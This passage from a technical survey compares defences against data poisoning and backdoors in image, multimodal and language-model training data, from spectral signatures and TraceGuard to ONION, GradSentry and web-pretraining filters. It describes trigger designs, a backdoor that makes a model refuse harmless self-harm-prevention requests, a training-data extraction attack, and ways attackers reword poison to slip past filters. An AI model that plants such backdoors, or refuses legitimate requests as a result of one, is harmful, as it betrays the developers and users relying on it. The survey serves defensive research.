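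*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a much less favourable test, in which the poisoned images had plausible labels and no visible trigger. The researchers identified the class that contained the 100 poisoned images among 800, and let the filter flag about 135. For most pairs of classes they tried, the filter caught none of the poisoned images, and at best it caught almost half. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 17. The direction of greatest variation probably reflected some natural difference among the images, with the poisoned ones near the middle.

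### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues also start by training a model on the suspect data. They take the outputs of its last hidden layer, just before the final answer, and group them by label. They then compress each output to 10 numbers and split each group in two with an algorithm called k-means. K-means assigns each output to the nearer of two centroids, recalculates the centroids, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.

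K-means returns two clusters whether or not the data contains poison, so the defender needs a way to tell whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tested three ways to do this.

The check that takes the least computation is to compare cluster sizes. If the attacker can poison at most 20% of a label's records, a cluster with less than 20% of them is suspicious. The defender has to guess that limit in advance. In tests with 15% of a label poisoned, the smaller cluster usually contained about 15% of the records, while most clean labels split more evenly. But some clean labels split 30 to 70, and a label with 30% poison split 29 to 71, so size alone could not distinguish them.

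The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. It compares each record's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the other cluster, and a higher score means the clusters are better separated. Clean labels scored at most 0.11. Most poisoned labels scored higher, but two scored 0.10 and 0.09.

The most reliable test was to remove a cluster, train a new model without it, and use that model to classify the removed records. Let l be the number of records that get the label they already had, and p the number that get the most common other label. The defender treats the cluster as poisoned if l/p is below 1. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The test requires another training run and assumes that the poisoned records have wrong labels. If they are correctly labeled (clean-label poison), the new model would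 probably give them the labels they already had, and the cluster would pass.

When the researchers checked the clusters against the records they knew were poisoned, the two matched almost perfectly. Besides the result on digits, they reported 100% accuracy on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, and on film reviews when positive reviews ending in "travelerthehorse" made up about 10% of those labelled negative. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class hardly affected the result. They also repaired the model without retraining it from scratch, by giving the poisoned digits their correct labels and continuing training. This took 14 passes through those images instead of 80 through the full dataset.

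These are high poison rates. On the traffic signs, the researchers couldn't plant a backdoor with 10% poison or less, so they had no working attack to detect at those rates. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that examples with subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, don't separate well from clean ones in the feature space.

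The silhouette score can also fail to distinguish sets of clean images from sets that include images with natural backdoor triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, which found natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor, tested the score on sets of images with and without these triggers. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets that included triggered images.

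### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that a backdoor attack can succeed with too few poisoned images for spectral signatures to remove it. With a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 and 125 poisoned images, the backdoor worked 63% of the time. The spectral method removed the backdoor completely when there were at least 512 poisoned images, but failed when there were between 64 and 256. In that range, filtering even made the backdoor stronger, because it removed mostly clean images. Tran and colleagues had often succeeded with the method at 250 poisoned images, so the limit evidently depends on the trigger and the model.

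The method fails when clean records vary more along some other axis than along the one that separates the poison. In the earlier example, the poison raised the variance along that axis to 4.2. If the clean records had a variance of 9 along another axis, perhaps because some birds are in flight and others are perched, the method would pick that axis instead and remove records of birds in unusual poses.

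SPECTRE corrects for this by *whitening*, which rescales the embeddings so that the clean data have the same variance in every direction. In the example, the variance due to pose falls from 9 to 1, while the variance along the poison's axis stays at 4.2 and becomes the largest. The scaling has to be based on the clean records alone, because using the covariance of the whole dataset would give every axis a variance of 1 and remove the poison's signature.

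The defender doesn't know which records are clean, so SPECTRE uses robust estimates of their mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂, which a minority of poisoned records cannot shift very far. Each embedding h becomes

h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂)

The number of records that robust estimation needs grows roughly with d²/ε², where d is the length of the embedding and ε is the poison rate. The embeddings here had 4,096 numbers, so at a poison rate of 5% the formula gives several billion records, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per label. SPECTRE therefore first compresses the embeddings to a much smaller number of dimensions, k. If k is too small, the compression may discard the direction that reveals the poison, and if k is too large, the estimates become unreliable. In one test, even a moderate k of 60 failed completely, so Hayase and colleagues added a procedure for choosing k.

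The last step is to score each image. The defender could use the length of h̃, which weights every direction equally, or its projection onto the single direction in which the data vary most. SPECTRE combines the two by weighting all directions but giving more weight to those with more variance. With 500 poisoned images in the data, removing the highest-scoring images left 3 poisoned images when the score was length, 118 when it was the projection, and none when it was SPECTRE's weighted score. With 250 poisoned images and two different triggers, the numbers left were 69, 97 and 30.

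In tests with the one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every number of poisoned images, including the range where spectral signatures had failed. Like spectral signatures, it needs an estimate of the poison rate, and it removes 1.5 times the estimated number of poisoned records. It also needs the label the attacker chose, which a separate algorithm estimates. The mathematical guarantee for the robust estimates assumes that clean embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, but real embeddings may not.

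*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found that SPECTRE was unreliable against a new attack. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images, and the attack plants its trigger during the compression. The researchers gave SPECTRE the correct label to examine. It separated the poison well in some tests on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on STL10, another photo dataset, never exceeded 50%.

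*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models that process program code instead of images. Every attack in the study succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. At that poisoning rate, Tran and colleagues' condition requires a very wide separation.

### TraceGuard and image-text data

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first training run by using CLIP, a public OpenAI encoder that gives pictures and texts comparable embeddings. It filters datasets in which each record is a picture with some text, such as a caption or an answer to a question.

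TraceGuard looks for the side effects of a trigger, because a public encoder may not detect the trigger itself. Li and colleagues argue that a small number of poisoned records can change a model only if those records push it in the same direction, which requires a shared pattern. That pattern may leave traces in the dataset, such as a phrase that recurs with unrelated pictures. Their mathematics covers the effect on the model being trained but doesn't prove that CLIP embeddings will reveal the pattern, which they treat as a prediction to test.

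TraceGuard computes six features for each record. Suppose an attacker gives a picture of a dog the caption "a photo of a banana".

- *Image-to-text support* finds the ten most similar pictures and measures how closely their captions resemble this one. The neighbours' captions are about dogs, so the support is low.
- *Text-to-image support* does the reverse, by finding the ten most similar captions and comparing their pictures.
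- *Neighbour disagreement* moves from the record to similar pictures and then to records with similar captions, repeats this in the opposite order, and measures how different the destinations are.
- *Image-text support gap* measures how much less similar the neighbours are in one form than in the other. The dog's neighbours have very similar pictures but dissimilar captions.
- *Text-span frequency* is the share of the dataset that contains the record's most common short phrase.
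- *Text-span erasure gain* deletes each phrase in turn and records the largest rise in image-to-text support. Deleting "banana" might raise it considerably.

To test the features, the researchers weakened five attacks without changing the number of poisoned records. The stronger an attack was, the further its poison lay from the clean data, but the features that showed this differed between attacks. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean records, neighbour disagreement caught 90% of the poison from one attack and 9% from another. Phrase frequency caught all the poison from the second attack. For a third attack, no single feature caught more than 28%.

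TraceGuard therefore combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place a record in their top 10%. This count, a, runs from 0 to 5. The program takes the ranking whose top records most often rank highly in the others as well, and considers cutting it off at fractions p from 1% to 70%. For each cut-off, it calculates the contrast c, which is the average count above the cut-off minus the average below it. It chooses the fraction that maximises

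p × (c − 2)

among those with a contrast of at least 1.

Suppose the top 5% of records have an average count of 4.5. The average for the whole dataset is always 0.5, so the rest average about 0.29. The contrast is 4.21, and the formula gives 0.11. If the top 10% have an average count of 2.9, the formula gives only 0.07, so the program stops at 5%.

It then searches for an uncommon phrase that recurs among the suspicious records. If it finds one, every record containing the phrase becomes a candidate for removal, including those below the cut-off. If it finds none, it looks for a sharp drop in the feature values near the top of a ranking. It removes the alternative set with the greatest contrast, or the original set if no alternative qualifies. The defender doesn't have to supply a poison rate.

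Li and colleagues compared their filter with three others on 19 poisoned datasets. CLIPScore filtering removes records whose picture and caption have dissimilar CLIP embeddings. VDC uses a model that handles both images and text to check whether the picture and caption match. Detect-CLIP flags records with unusual density among neighbouring embeddings. Each cell below gives the percentage of poisoned records caught, then the percentage of clean records removed.

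| Dataset | TraceGuard | VDC | CLIPScore | Detect-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 19 | 98.4 / 5.4 | 46.9 / 23.0 | 36.5 / 4.6 | 7.4 / 3.8 |
| Targeted Poisoning | 100 / 4.8 | 32.0 / 31.0 | 100 / 4.8 | 0 / 0 |
| Shadowcast | 100 / 7.4 | 14.0 / 23.4 | 0 / 5.2 | 50.0 / 5.0 |
| BadMLLM | 99.5 / 16.2 | 11.6 / 7.8 | 6.5 / 4.4 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 91.3 / 4.1 | 93.8 / 31.1 | 93.7 / 4.1 | 0 / 0 |
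| BadCLIP++ | 100 / 4.7 | 89.7 / 31.0 | 26.3 / 4.9 | 6.3 / 4.9 |

TraceGuard has a large advantage and always caught at least 90% of the poison. CLIPScore caught more than 93% in six datasets and at most 26% in the other thirteen, so its average is typical of neither group. The comparison doesn't include spectral signatures, activation clustering or SPECTRE, so it doesn't measure how much detection a defender loses by using a public encoder.

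Training on the filtered data left the attack measure at or below 1% in 13 cases and at or below 10% in 17. These include two attacks that had barely worked before filtering. ToxicTextCLIP shows that an attack can still succeed when the filter misses a few records. Its success rate was 93.1% without the filter and 94.0% with it. In a separate test, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left the rate at 79%, while removing all the poison reduced it to 1.6%. Filtering also lowered performance on normal tasks, by 18.8 percentage points in the Shadowcast test and by 14.2 in another.

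### What filters caught of the BadCLIP++ poison

Many attackers replace an image's whole caption with the text they want the model to associate with a trigger, which creates an obvious mismatch with the image. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that keeps the original caption and inserts the target phrase at a random point. The trigger in the image resembles a QR code, a familiar sight on posters and packaging.

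Liang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded more than 99.9% of the time against each of 19 defences. These include filters, methods that repair a trained model, and methods that inspect its inputs. In some versions of the attack, the attacker also controls training. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how much poison any particular filter caught.

In Li and colleagues' comparison, CLIPScore caught only about a quarter of the BadCLIP++ poison, probably because the original caption still matched the picture. VDC caught almost 90%, but it also removed 31% of the clean records, and the attack's success rate fell by only 24 percentage points. TraceGuard caught all the poison and reduced the success rate from 91.4% to 3.2%. Without TraceGuard's two phrase features, the attack still succeeded 89.2% of the time, so the inserted phrases seem to have been an important clue.

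However, TraceGuard's success against this attack depended on the poison rate. When the researchers varied the rate, the filter worked at 20% but missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%. Liang and colleagues report that the attack works with only 0.3% poison. Together, these findings are hard to reconcile with the 100% result in the main comparison, which is supposed to follow the poison rates in the original papers.

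Attackers who know about TraceGuard can also rewrite their poison to avoid it. In one test, using two alternative wordings for the target text reduced the share of poison caught from 100% to 12.7%. The filter is sensitive to the choice of encoder, and it misses some poison when a dataset contains several attacks.

Li and colleagues also ran TraceGuard on datasets with no poison. It removed 5% to 10% of the records when all the data came from one source, and 20% when they came from several. This is partly because its selection rule always removes something. If no cut-off produces enough contrast, the program removes the smallest fraction, 1%.

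## Unusual wording and unusual gradients in fine-tuning text

TraceGuard can check a caption against its picture, but a fine-tuning record for a language model is usually just a prompt and an answer, so a filter has only text to check. Some filters measure how unusual the wording is. Others calculate how training on the record would change a model, which can be unusual even when the wording isn't.

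### Perplexity and inserted words

Another way to write the perplexity formula is

perplexity(x) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

where p_t is the probability that a language model gives to token t after the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives the four words of "I love this film" the probabilities 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0001, and the perplexity is 0.0001^(−1/4), or 10.

Now suppose an attacker inserts "cf", a meaningless token that researchers often use as a trigger, so the sentence becomes "I love cf this film". The model gives "cf" a probability of 0.00001, and the interruption lowers the probability of "this" to 0.02. The product of the five probabilities is 10⁻¹⁰, and the perplexity rises to 100.

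Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, use jumps like this one to find triggers. Their program deletes each word in turn and computes

f_i = p₀ − p_i

where p₀ is now the perplexity of the whole sentence and p_i its perplexity without word i. Deleting "cf" brings the perplexity back from 100 to 10, so "cf" scores 90. The program removes every word that scores above a threshold, which the defender can tune on clean text or simply set to zero.

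ONION was designed to keep the trigger from reaching a trained model by cleaning the model's inputs. A defender can adapt it to screen training data by flagging any record that contains a high-scoring word.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on sentences from film reviews, with GPT-2 as the language model and rare tokens as triggers. It removed the trigger from about 76% of the poisoned sentences. The backdoor in a BERT classifier always worked when the trigger stayed in, and worked 18% of the time when ONION removed it. However, 44% of the words ONION removed from these sentences were not triggers, and most of the words it wrongly removed were rare. In the clean sentence "The movie exists for its soccer action and its fine acting", the word "soccer" scored 86.90. The trigger "mb" in another sentence scored 86.88, so no threshold could remove that trigger and keep "soccer".

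Triggers made of more natural text were often harder to remove. When the attacker inserted a whole sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie", ONION reduced the success rate on the film reviews by only 22 to 34 percentage points. Each word in that sentence fits its neighbours, so deleting one doesn't make the text much more fluent. The results for common single words varied by model. In an older type of network, ONION lowered the success rate by 12 points for common words and 46 for rare ones, but in BERT the figures were 55 and 60.

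The ONION paper also compares its method with BKI, an earlier method that, unlike ONION, filters training data. BKI looks for words that are both frequent in the training set and important to the trained model's answers, then deletes the records that contain them. It lowered the attack success rate by 16 points on average, compared with 44 for ONION.

### Triggers without an odd word

Instead of inserting a trigger word, an attacker can rewrite a sentence so that its style, grammatical structure, or choice of synonyms acts as the trigger. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ONION has difficulty with these attacks, because there may be no single word whose removal makes the sentence much more fluent.

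Later tests confirm this. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) tested ONION on poisoned sentences whose trigger preserved the syntax, and ONION missed far more of them than it caught. In *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a backdoor triggered by Bible-style text still worked 93% to 99% of the time after ONION had cleaned the inputs. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that a trigger based on emotional style succeeded at least 98% of the time on news articles.

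More surprisingly, ONION also failed against rare tokens on three of the four question-answering datasets that Zhao and colleagues used. The attack still succeeded 91% to 96% of the time on those three, compared with 6% on the fourth. Text length may be part of the reason. In a text of 200 tokens with a perplexity of 10, inserting the same "cf" would raise the perplexity only to about 10.6, so its score would be 0.6 instead of 90. Two of the three datasets have long prompts, which include a passage to read, but the third doesn't, so length can't fully explain the failures.

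### When poisoned text is more predictable than clean text

*High-loss filtering* uses the model's loss on the answer instead of the prompt. This loss is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, given the prompt, which is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. If an attacker labels a cheerful message "negative", a model that can recognize the message's sentiment should assign that label a low probability, so the record should have a high loss. In principle this works for any trigger, including a style, as long as the answer is wrong and the model hasn't yet learned to produce it.

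Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested both kinds of filter. They studied an attacker who publishes training data that raises a model's score on a popular test, so that developers have a reason to use it. The data also contain a backdoor. They used three tasks:

- On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the trigger was a change in the format of the option labels, and the backdoor made the model choose the content of option A.
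- On TweetEval, which asks whether tweets are positive or negative, the trigger was any text about AI, and the backdoor made the model answer "negative".
- On FalseReject, which contains harmless requests that models often refuse, the triggers were requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the harm from drugs, and the backdoor made the model refuse.

The poison rates were 5%, 10% and 2%. With ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the backdoor worked 82% to 100% of the time in all 30 combinations of task, attack scenario and small model. When the researchers instead trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, the backdoor worked at most 30% of the time.

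They measured how well perplexity separated poisoned from clean prompts with *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if the poisoned prompts score 20 and 40 and the clean ones score 30, 50 and 60, the poisoned prompt scores higher in one of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 1/6, or about 0.17. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the filter ranks almost every poisoned prompt below almost every clean one.

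| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Poison caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% |
| TweetEval | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% |

In all three tasks, the poisoned prompts tended to be more predictable than the clean ones. A filter that removed the most surprising records would therefore catch fewer poisoned prompts than one that removed records at random.

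Wu, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that removing the most predictable records instead might help. Reversing the ranking in this way gives an AUROC of 0.586 on MMLU, 0.902 on TweetEval and 0.916 on FalseReject. The last two values are high, but AUROC doesn't measure how much poison the filter would catch at a tolerable false-positive rate. If the scores of poisoned and clean records followed bell curves of equal width, a filter with a false-positive rate of 5% would catch about 9% of the poison on MMLU, 57% on TweetEval and 62% on FalseReject. With 2% poison, as in FalseReject, about four-fifths of the records it removed would be clean.

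A bigger problem is that a reversed filter would also remove untampered records with similar prompts. For TweetEval and FalseReject, the attacker picked prompts that already dealt with the chosen topic and changed only the answers, so the prompts' low perplexity must come from the topic or from the way people write about it. Perhaps people who tweet about AI write more conventional sentences than the average tweeter. On FalseReject, the untampered records removed could include correctly answered questions about preventing self-harm, which a model should learn from.

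A defender also needs to know in advance whether to look for high or low perplexity, because rare tokens raise it and these topics lowered it. Flagging both extremes would cover both cases, but the two would have to share the same limit on false positives.

Ranking the records by the loss on their answers gave an even more lopsided result, with an AUROC of 0.029 on MMLU and 0.000 on the other two tasks. Following a method that Wan and colleagues proposed in 2023, the researchers first fine-tuned a model on the poisoned data for two full passes. By then the model had learned the backdoor, so its loss on the poisoned answers was low.

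Reversing this ranking would separate the groups almost perfectly, and the reason is more convincing than it is for the prompts. A rule such as "if the text mentions AI, answer 'negative'" is much simpler than judging the mood of a tweet, so a model can learn it sooner. But the result depends on when the loss is measured. A wrong answer should have a high loss before training and a low one once the model has learned the backdoor, so its loss must look ordinary at some point in between. Clean records with stock answers would also get a low loss. Wu, Hong and colleagues ran each test once, so it is uncertain how reliably a low-loss filter would work.

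### Poisoned maths questions from a crowd

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested several other text filters on poison that contains no wrong answers. In their scenario, a company fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from its users, and one user wants the finished model to reveal the questions other users contributed.

To do this, the attacker submits records in which the prompt asks for a question on a topic such as matrices, and the answer is an ordinary question on that topic. Fine-tuning on these records makes the model more likely to reproduce questions from its training data when asked for one. With 100 poisoned records added to 5,040 clean ones, the attacker could recover 8.4% of other users' maths questions almost word for word from a 14-billion-parameter model, up from 2.4% without them.

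The researchers tried three text anomaly detectors. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text. DATE trains a model on tasks generated automatically from the text, some about single tokens and some about whole sequences. SIK converts text embeddings into sparser features. Each detector scored the prompts alone, the answers alone, and the two together, and flagged the most unusual 2%. The researchers also had a language model judge each record for relevance, safety, privacy and similar qualities.

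They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that catches nothing. Five of the ten combinations caught no poison. The best, CVDD on the answers alone, had a precision of 36.9%, a recall of 38.8% and an F1 of 0.378. Its precision is consistent with 38 of 103 flagged answers being poisoned. When CVDD scored the prompts and answers together, its F1 fell to 0.139. It may have done best on the answers alone because the poisoned answers were questions, whereas most of the clean ones were probably solutions.

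No other combination had an F1 above 0.04. The judge's precision was 1.7%, slightly worse than the 1.9% or so expected from choosing records at random. This isn't surprising, since a clear maths question on the requested topic is a good answer to the prompt.

DATE's higher recall on prompts, 40%, is misleading because it probably represents two prompts out of five. The attacker used only five topics, and the researchers removed duplicate texts before scoring. In the original data, each of the five prompts would have appeared about 20 times, a collective anomaly that removing the duplicates concealed. A program that counted repeated prompts might have found all 100 records, at least until the attacker began to vary the wording.

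### CUBE and clusters of hidden states

Each record in the maths attack is harmless to read, and the damage comes from what the model learns from it. Some filters are designed to measure more directly what a model learns from each record.

CUBE (Cui et al., 2022) extends the idea behind activation clustering to text. It also requires training a model on the suspect data first. It then uses an algorithm that looks for dense groups to cluster the records by their last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its output.

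*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) plotted these hidden states for a poisoned set of trivia questions. The clean records formed more than one cluster, and so did the poisoned ones. That makes it hard to decide which clusters to discard, and in the paper's tests CUBE removed the poisoned records but also many clean ones.

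### GraCeFul and clusters of gradients

Wu, Cheng and colleagues' own method, GraCeFul, avoids the first training run by using *gradients*. A record's gradient contains one number for each weight in the model, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the loss on the record. Training uses these numbers to adjust the weights. A defender can compute them without making the adjustment, so the model never has to learn from the poisoned records.

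GraCeFul has four steps:

1. Compute each record's gradient for the model's output layer, which turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This gradient is a large table with a row for each token and a column for each number in the hidden state.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, the operation behind JPEG compression, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of slow and fast waves. Keep only the slowest eighth in each direction, or 1/64 of the table.
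3. Compress what remains to 32 numbers.
4. Split the records into two clusters by cosine similarity and discard the smaller one.

For Llama-2-7B, the main model in the tests, the table has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million numbers. The second step reduces that to about 2 million.

The explanation is similar to the one for the low-loss poison. A backdoor connects many different prompts to one response, which is a simpler pattern than the many prompts and many answers in clean data. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that models learn this simpler connection faster and that the difference is visible in the slow waves. However, the order of the columns in an output layer is arbitrary, so it isn't obvious what a slow wave across them represents. The transform may help mainly by compressing the gradients in a consistent way.

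GraCeFul's effectiveness depends heavily on which layer the gradients come from. It worked as well with gradients from the model's last attention layer as with those from the output layer. When it used gradients from the first attention layer, the backdoors still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time after filtering.

Like k-means, GraCeFul returns two clusters even when the data contain no poison, so it removes clean records in that case. If the poison makes up more than half the data, it may keep the poison and discard everything else. The defender also needs access to the model's weights, so a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model through an online service can't use GraCeFul on that model.

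### GradSentry and spectral entropy

Zhao and colleagues' GradSentry uses the same output-layer gradient but scores each record without comparing it with others. It keeps the first eighth of the gradient's rows and columns and applies singular value decomposition, which breaks this smaller table into separate directions and gives each one a strength, called its singular value.

Let σ_1, …, σ_k be the k largest singular values. GradSentry uses 16 of them by default. It first divides each by their total:

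p_j = σ_j / (σ_1 + … + σ_k)

The score is the *spectral entropy* of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_k log p_k) / log k

The score is near 0 when one direction accounts for almost all of the gradient and 1 when the gradient is spread evenly over all k directions.

For example, when k = 4 and the shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the sum in the brackets is about −0.64. A share of 0 contributes nothing. Dividing 0.64 by log 4, about 1.39, gives a score of 0.46. If the shares are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the sum is about −1.37, and the score is 0.99.

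Zhao and colleagues expect clean records to score low because these records mostly reinforce what the model already does. A poisoned record trains the model to produce both the ordinary answer and the attacker's addition, which should spread its gradient over more directions.

To set the threshold, GradSentry draws a smoothed histogram of all the scores and finds the lowest point between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1. If it doesn't find two clear peaks, it uses 0.7. In the example above, that would remove the second record and keep the first. The best threshold differed between models, from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B to about 0.80 for Vicuna-7B, so the fallback value won't suit every model equally well.

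GradSentry scores each record using only that record, so it can still work when most of the data are poisoned. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per record with a 7-billion-parameter model. This adds up to little time for 5,000 fine-tuning records, but one processor would need about 230 days to score a billion web pages at 20 milliseconds each.

### The same ending in every test attack

Zhao and colleagues tested four triggers: rare tokens, a fixed sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, and the style of the Bible. GradSentry worked almost equally well against all of them, including the style that ONION missed. But every attack kept the correct answer and added the same invitation to click a malicious link for more information. Wu, Cheng and colleagues used the same ending in their tests of GraCeFul.

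The score may therefore respond to the ending and depend little on the trigger. Zhao and colleagues' attempt to evade their own filter, GradSentry, supports this. They added ordinary sentences to the prompts and changed how much of the correct answer came before the link, but the filter still caught all the poisoned records. Their explanation is that the ending dominates the gradient's singular values, whatever else the record contains.

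It could even be responding to the length of the answer. Zhao and colleagues give the gradient of the output layer as a sum with one term per token:

gradient = Σ (p_t − e_t) h_tᵀ

Here p_t is the list of the model's probabilities for all possible tokens at position t, e_t is a list with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and h_t is the hidden state. Each term adds at most one new direction. If only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, which is common in fine-tuning, an answer of n tokens can score at most log n / log 16, for n up to 16. A one-token answer has a single direction and scores 0, and an answer needs at least seven tokens to reach the fallback threshold of 0.7.

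Clean answers in trivia datasets are often just a name or a date. The attacker's ending adds at least seven tokens, so its length alone could push a record over the threshold. A simple control would be to add a polite phrase of the same length to some clean answers and see whether GradSentry flags them, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

If length does drive the score, GradSentry would have trouble detecting a backdoor that changes an answer without making it longer. In the attack on TweetEval, clean and poisoned answers are both single labels, so all the records would have very low scores.

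## Odd form versus wrong content in web-scale pretraining data

Developers screen pretraining data with filters that use much less compute than GradSentry. They designed these filters to improve text quality, not to stop attackers, but the filters work largely by removing pages that look unusual. Most planted pages probably go through no other anomaly detection.

### A public pipeline, step by step

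Many companies keep their pretraining filters secret. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, published the whole recipe for FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they built it from Common Crawl, a public archive that has stored copies of web pages since 2007. Most public pipelines have similar steps, though the order varies and some leave out the last one:

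1. *Text extraction.* A program takes the main text from each page and drops menus and other boilerplate. FineWeb also uses a blocklist of addresses to exclude adult sites.
2. *Language identification.* A small classifier estimates the probability that the text is English. FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65.
3. *Quality heuristics.* Simple rules remove pages that are very short, contain many symbols or repeat themselves. FineWeb took many of its rules from the dataset behind the Gopher language model and from C4, an older web dataset.
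4. *Near-duplicate removal.* The program looks for groups of pages that are at least 75% similar and keeps one page from each group at random.
5. *Learned quality classifier.* A model scores each page for some desired property. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens, contains the pages that a classifier rated as highly educational.

Comparing every pair of pages would take far too long, so the fourth step uses hashes, which are numbers computed from a page's five-word phrases. Two pages agree on any one hash with a probability of about s, the share of their phrases that they have in common. The program computes 112 hashes per page in 14 groups of 8, and treats two pages as duplicates if all 8 match in any group. The probability of that is

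1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

or 77% when s is 0.75 and only 5% when s is 0.5. This finds most copies made from one template, but not pages that make the same claim in different words.

Like any anomaly filter, each step has a measure and a reference set. The language filter measures distance from English, and the heuristics measure distance from ordinary prose. Near-duplicate removal looks for collective anomalies. A learned classifier compares a page with examples of good text, which for GPT-3 were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. CC-100, another dataset, contains only text that had a low perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists "outliers" among the things its heuristics remove.

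The reference set is edited writing, which much of the web doesn't resemble, so a page can be typical of the web and still fail. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, heuristics removed 76% of the web pages and the English filter removed another 2.5%.

Penedo and colleagues chose each step by training small models with and without it and comparing their scores on standard benchmarks. They trained more than 70 models this way, and none of the comparisons involved poison. They removed duplicates only within each Common Crawl snapshot, which may help an attacker, because a planted page that stays online can enter the dataset once per snapshot. They made this choice because removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots discarded up to 90% of the data in the oldest ones and barely improved the scores. In one old snapshot, the text they kept was worse than the text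 they removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords.

### What it costs to plant a page

The NSA's figures on expired domains and Wikipedia come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The $60 that the NSA cites for COYO-700M would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either that dataset or LAION-400M, a similar list of captioned web images. To check whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

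The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. This made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, even though the captions were all unchanged. They also searched two datasets and found no signs that anybody had already carried out this attack.

Carlini and colleagues didn't examine whether planted text would survive the filters in a language model's pipeline. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated this for comments that an attacker posts on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with planted ones. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters for Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3, passed 5.5% of those. The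 overall probability is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor. The filters passed only 7.2% of the pages even with their original comments, so the planted text made little difference. The researchers posted nothing on live websites, where spam protection could block many attempts.

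Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the planted text, because some developers now rewrite web pages before training on them. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. A program can detect gibberish by its odd *form* without understanding the text, but a planted claim may be wrong only in its *content*, which cleaning up the form does not change.

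### Tools that feed crawlers nonsense and errors

Some artists and website owners object to AI companies collecting their work, and a few developers have built tools to disrupt it. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the output of three such tools through their own reproductions of four public pipelines.

Two of the tools, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by leading it through endless linked pages of generated text. Nepenthes chooses each word according to the ones just before it, so its phrases often make sense but its paragraphs don't. Iocaine's pages contain little more than titles and links. The third tool, Poison Fountain, generates computer code, technical documentation and some news that read normally but contain errors. Its developer describes the output as poisoned training data.

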